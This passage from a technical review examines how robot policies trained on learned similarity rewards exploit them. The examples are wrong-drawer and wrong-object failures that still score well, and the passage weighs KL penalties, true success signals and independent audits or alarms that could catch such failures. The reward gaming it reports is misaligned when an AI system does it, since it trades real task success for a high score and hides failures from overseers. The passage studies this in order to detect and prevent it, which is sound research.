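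Other methods avoid labels by treating everything the policy does as worse than the demonstrations. *PROGRESSOR* (2024) learns to estimate progress from expert videos. During policy training, it lowers its estimates for recent rollouts, a step called push-back, and continues to train on expert video so that the rollouts don't dominate training. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses push-back to reduce false positives in states that look familiar but that the agent has not explored.

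Huang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Contrastive Imitation Learning*, update the embedding itself. Their loss pulls pairs of expert examples together and pushes the agent's examples away from them. With one agent example, it is

−log[ e^(expert–expert cosine) / (e^(expert–expert cosine) + e^(expert–agent cosine)) ]

The loss is 0.69 when both cosines are 0.9, and it falls to 0.22 if training lowers the second to −0.5. The reward is the agent's cosine similarity with the expert in the updated space, so behaviour that scored well by accident soon stops scoring well. The method performed well on ten simulated control tasks, but its examples include the expert's actions, which ordinary video lacks.

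As the policy improves, more of its rollouts succeed, so treating every rollout as a failure also lowers the score of correct behaviour. The policy and the reward keep changing in response to each other, as in GAIL. Huang and colleagues describe adversarial imitation as hard to train and say its results depend on careful tuning of the discriminator's size and learning rate. Their method gives the embedding more structure, but the reward still changes during training. When the reward changes, a check made before training no longer applies to it. Updating the reward in stages, with real outcome labels and a new check each time, is slower but probably safer.

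### KL penalties, early stopping and true success signals

Neither a KL penalty nor an early stop makes the reward more accurate. In the second drawer experiment, the researchers measured the changes at four points during training on Robometer:

| Training rounds | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Stopping early would have prevented some of the harm but lost most of the benefit. The policies trained on Robometer multiplied by the classifier moved slightly further from the starting policy in KL divergence, yet wrong-object failures did not increase, so the direction in which the policies changed mattered more than how far they moved. A penalty or an early stop is therefore a sensible precaution against undiscovered failures, but a poor remedy for one the check has already found.

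A true success signal can keep every failure's score below that of a success, as in *SRPO*, but lookalike failures can still become more common at first. Suppose the drawer policy received 1 for each true success and 0.8 times Robometer's score for each failure. Wrong-object failures would then average about 0.49, above the overall mean of about 0.34, so the check would flag the reward. Leaving out the similarity reward is safer if the policy already succeeds often enough to learn from the success signal alone, as it did in the drawer task. If the policy almost never succeeds, the similarity reward may be necessary, and the lookalikes need monitoring until successes become common.

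### Auditing outcomes

All the repairs leave some failures uncorrected, so someone still has to examine what the trained policy does. Rocamonde and colleagues call independent monitoring crucial for agents trained on automated feedback. In practice, this means judging the outcome with something that wasn't used to produce the reward, such as a scale under the cup, the simulator's state or a person watching the video.

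An audit of 20 or 30 rollouts can reveal a common failure, but it is too small to show that a rare one hasn't increased. Even 40 trials per policy can be too few. In an earlier test of that size on the physical arm, *CriticHack* found that wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after training on Robometer, a difference that could easily be chance. The later experiment, with 120 trials per condition and three separate training runs, gave a much clearer result.

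Embedding distances can help decide which rollouts a person should watch. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses such a distance as an alarm instead of a reward. While a robot works, the system computes the optimal transport distance from the rollout so far to each demonstration. It calls for human help if the smallest distance exceeds a threshold set from successful rollouts. On four real tasks, including pouring marbles and folding a towel, the average of the alarm's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes was nearly 95%.

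Those policies had learned by imitation and had never been trained to reduce the distance. A policy trained on an embedding reward may have learned the failures that keep the distance small, and an alarm based on the same encoder would miss them. A different encoder and camera would make the alarm more independent. A human reviewer should also check a random sample of the rollouts that raise no alarm, preferably without knowing their scores.
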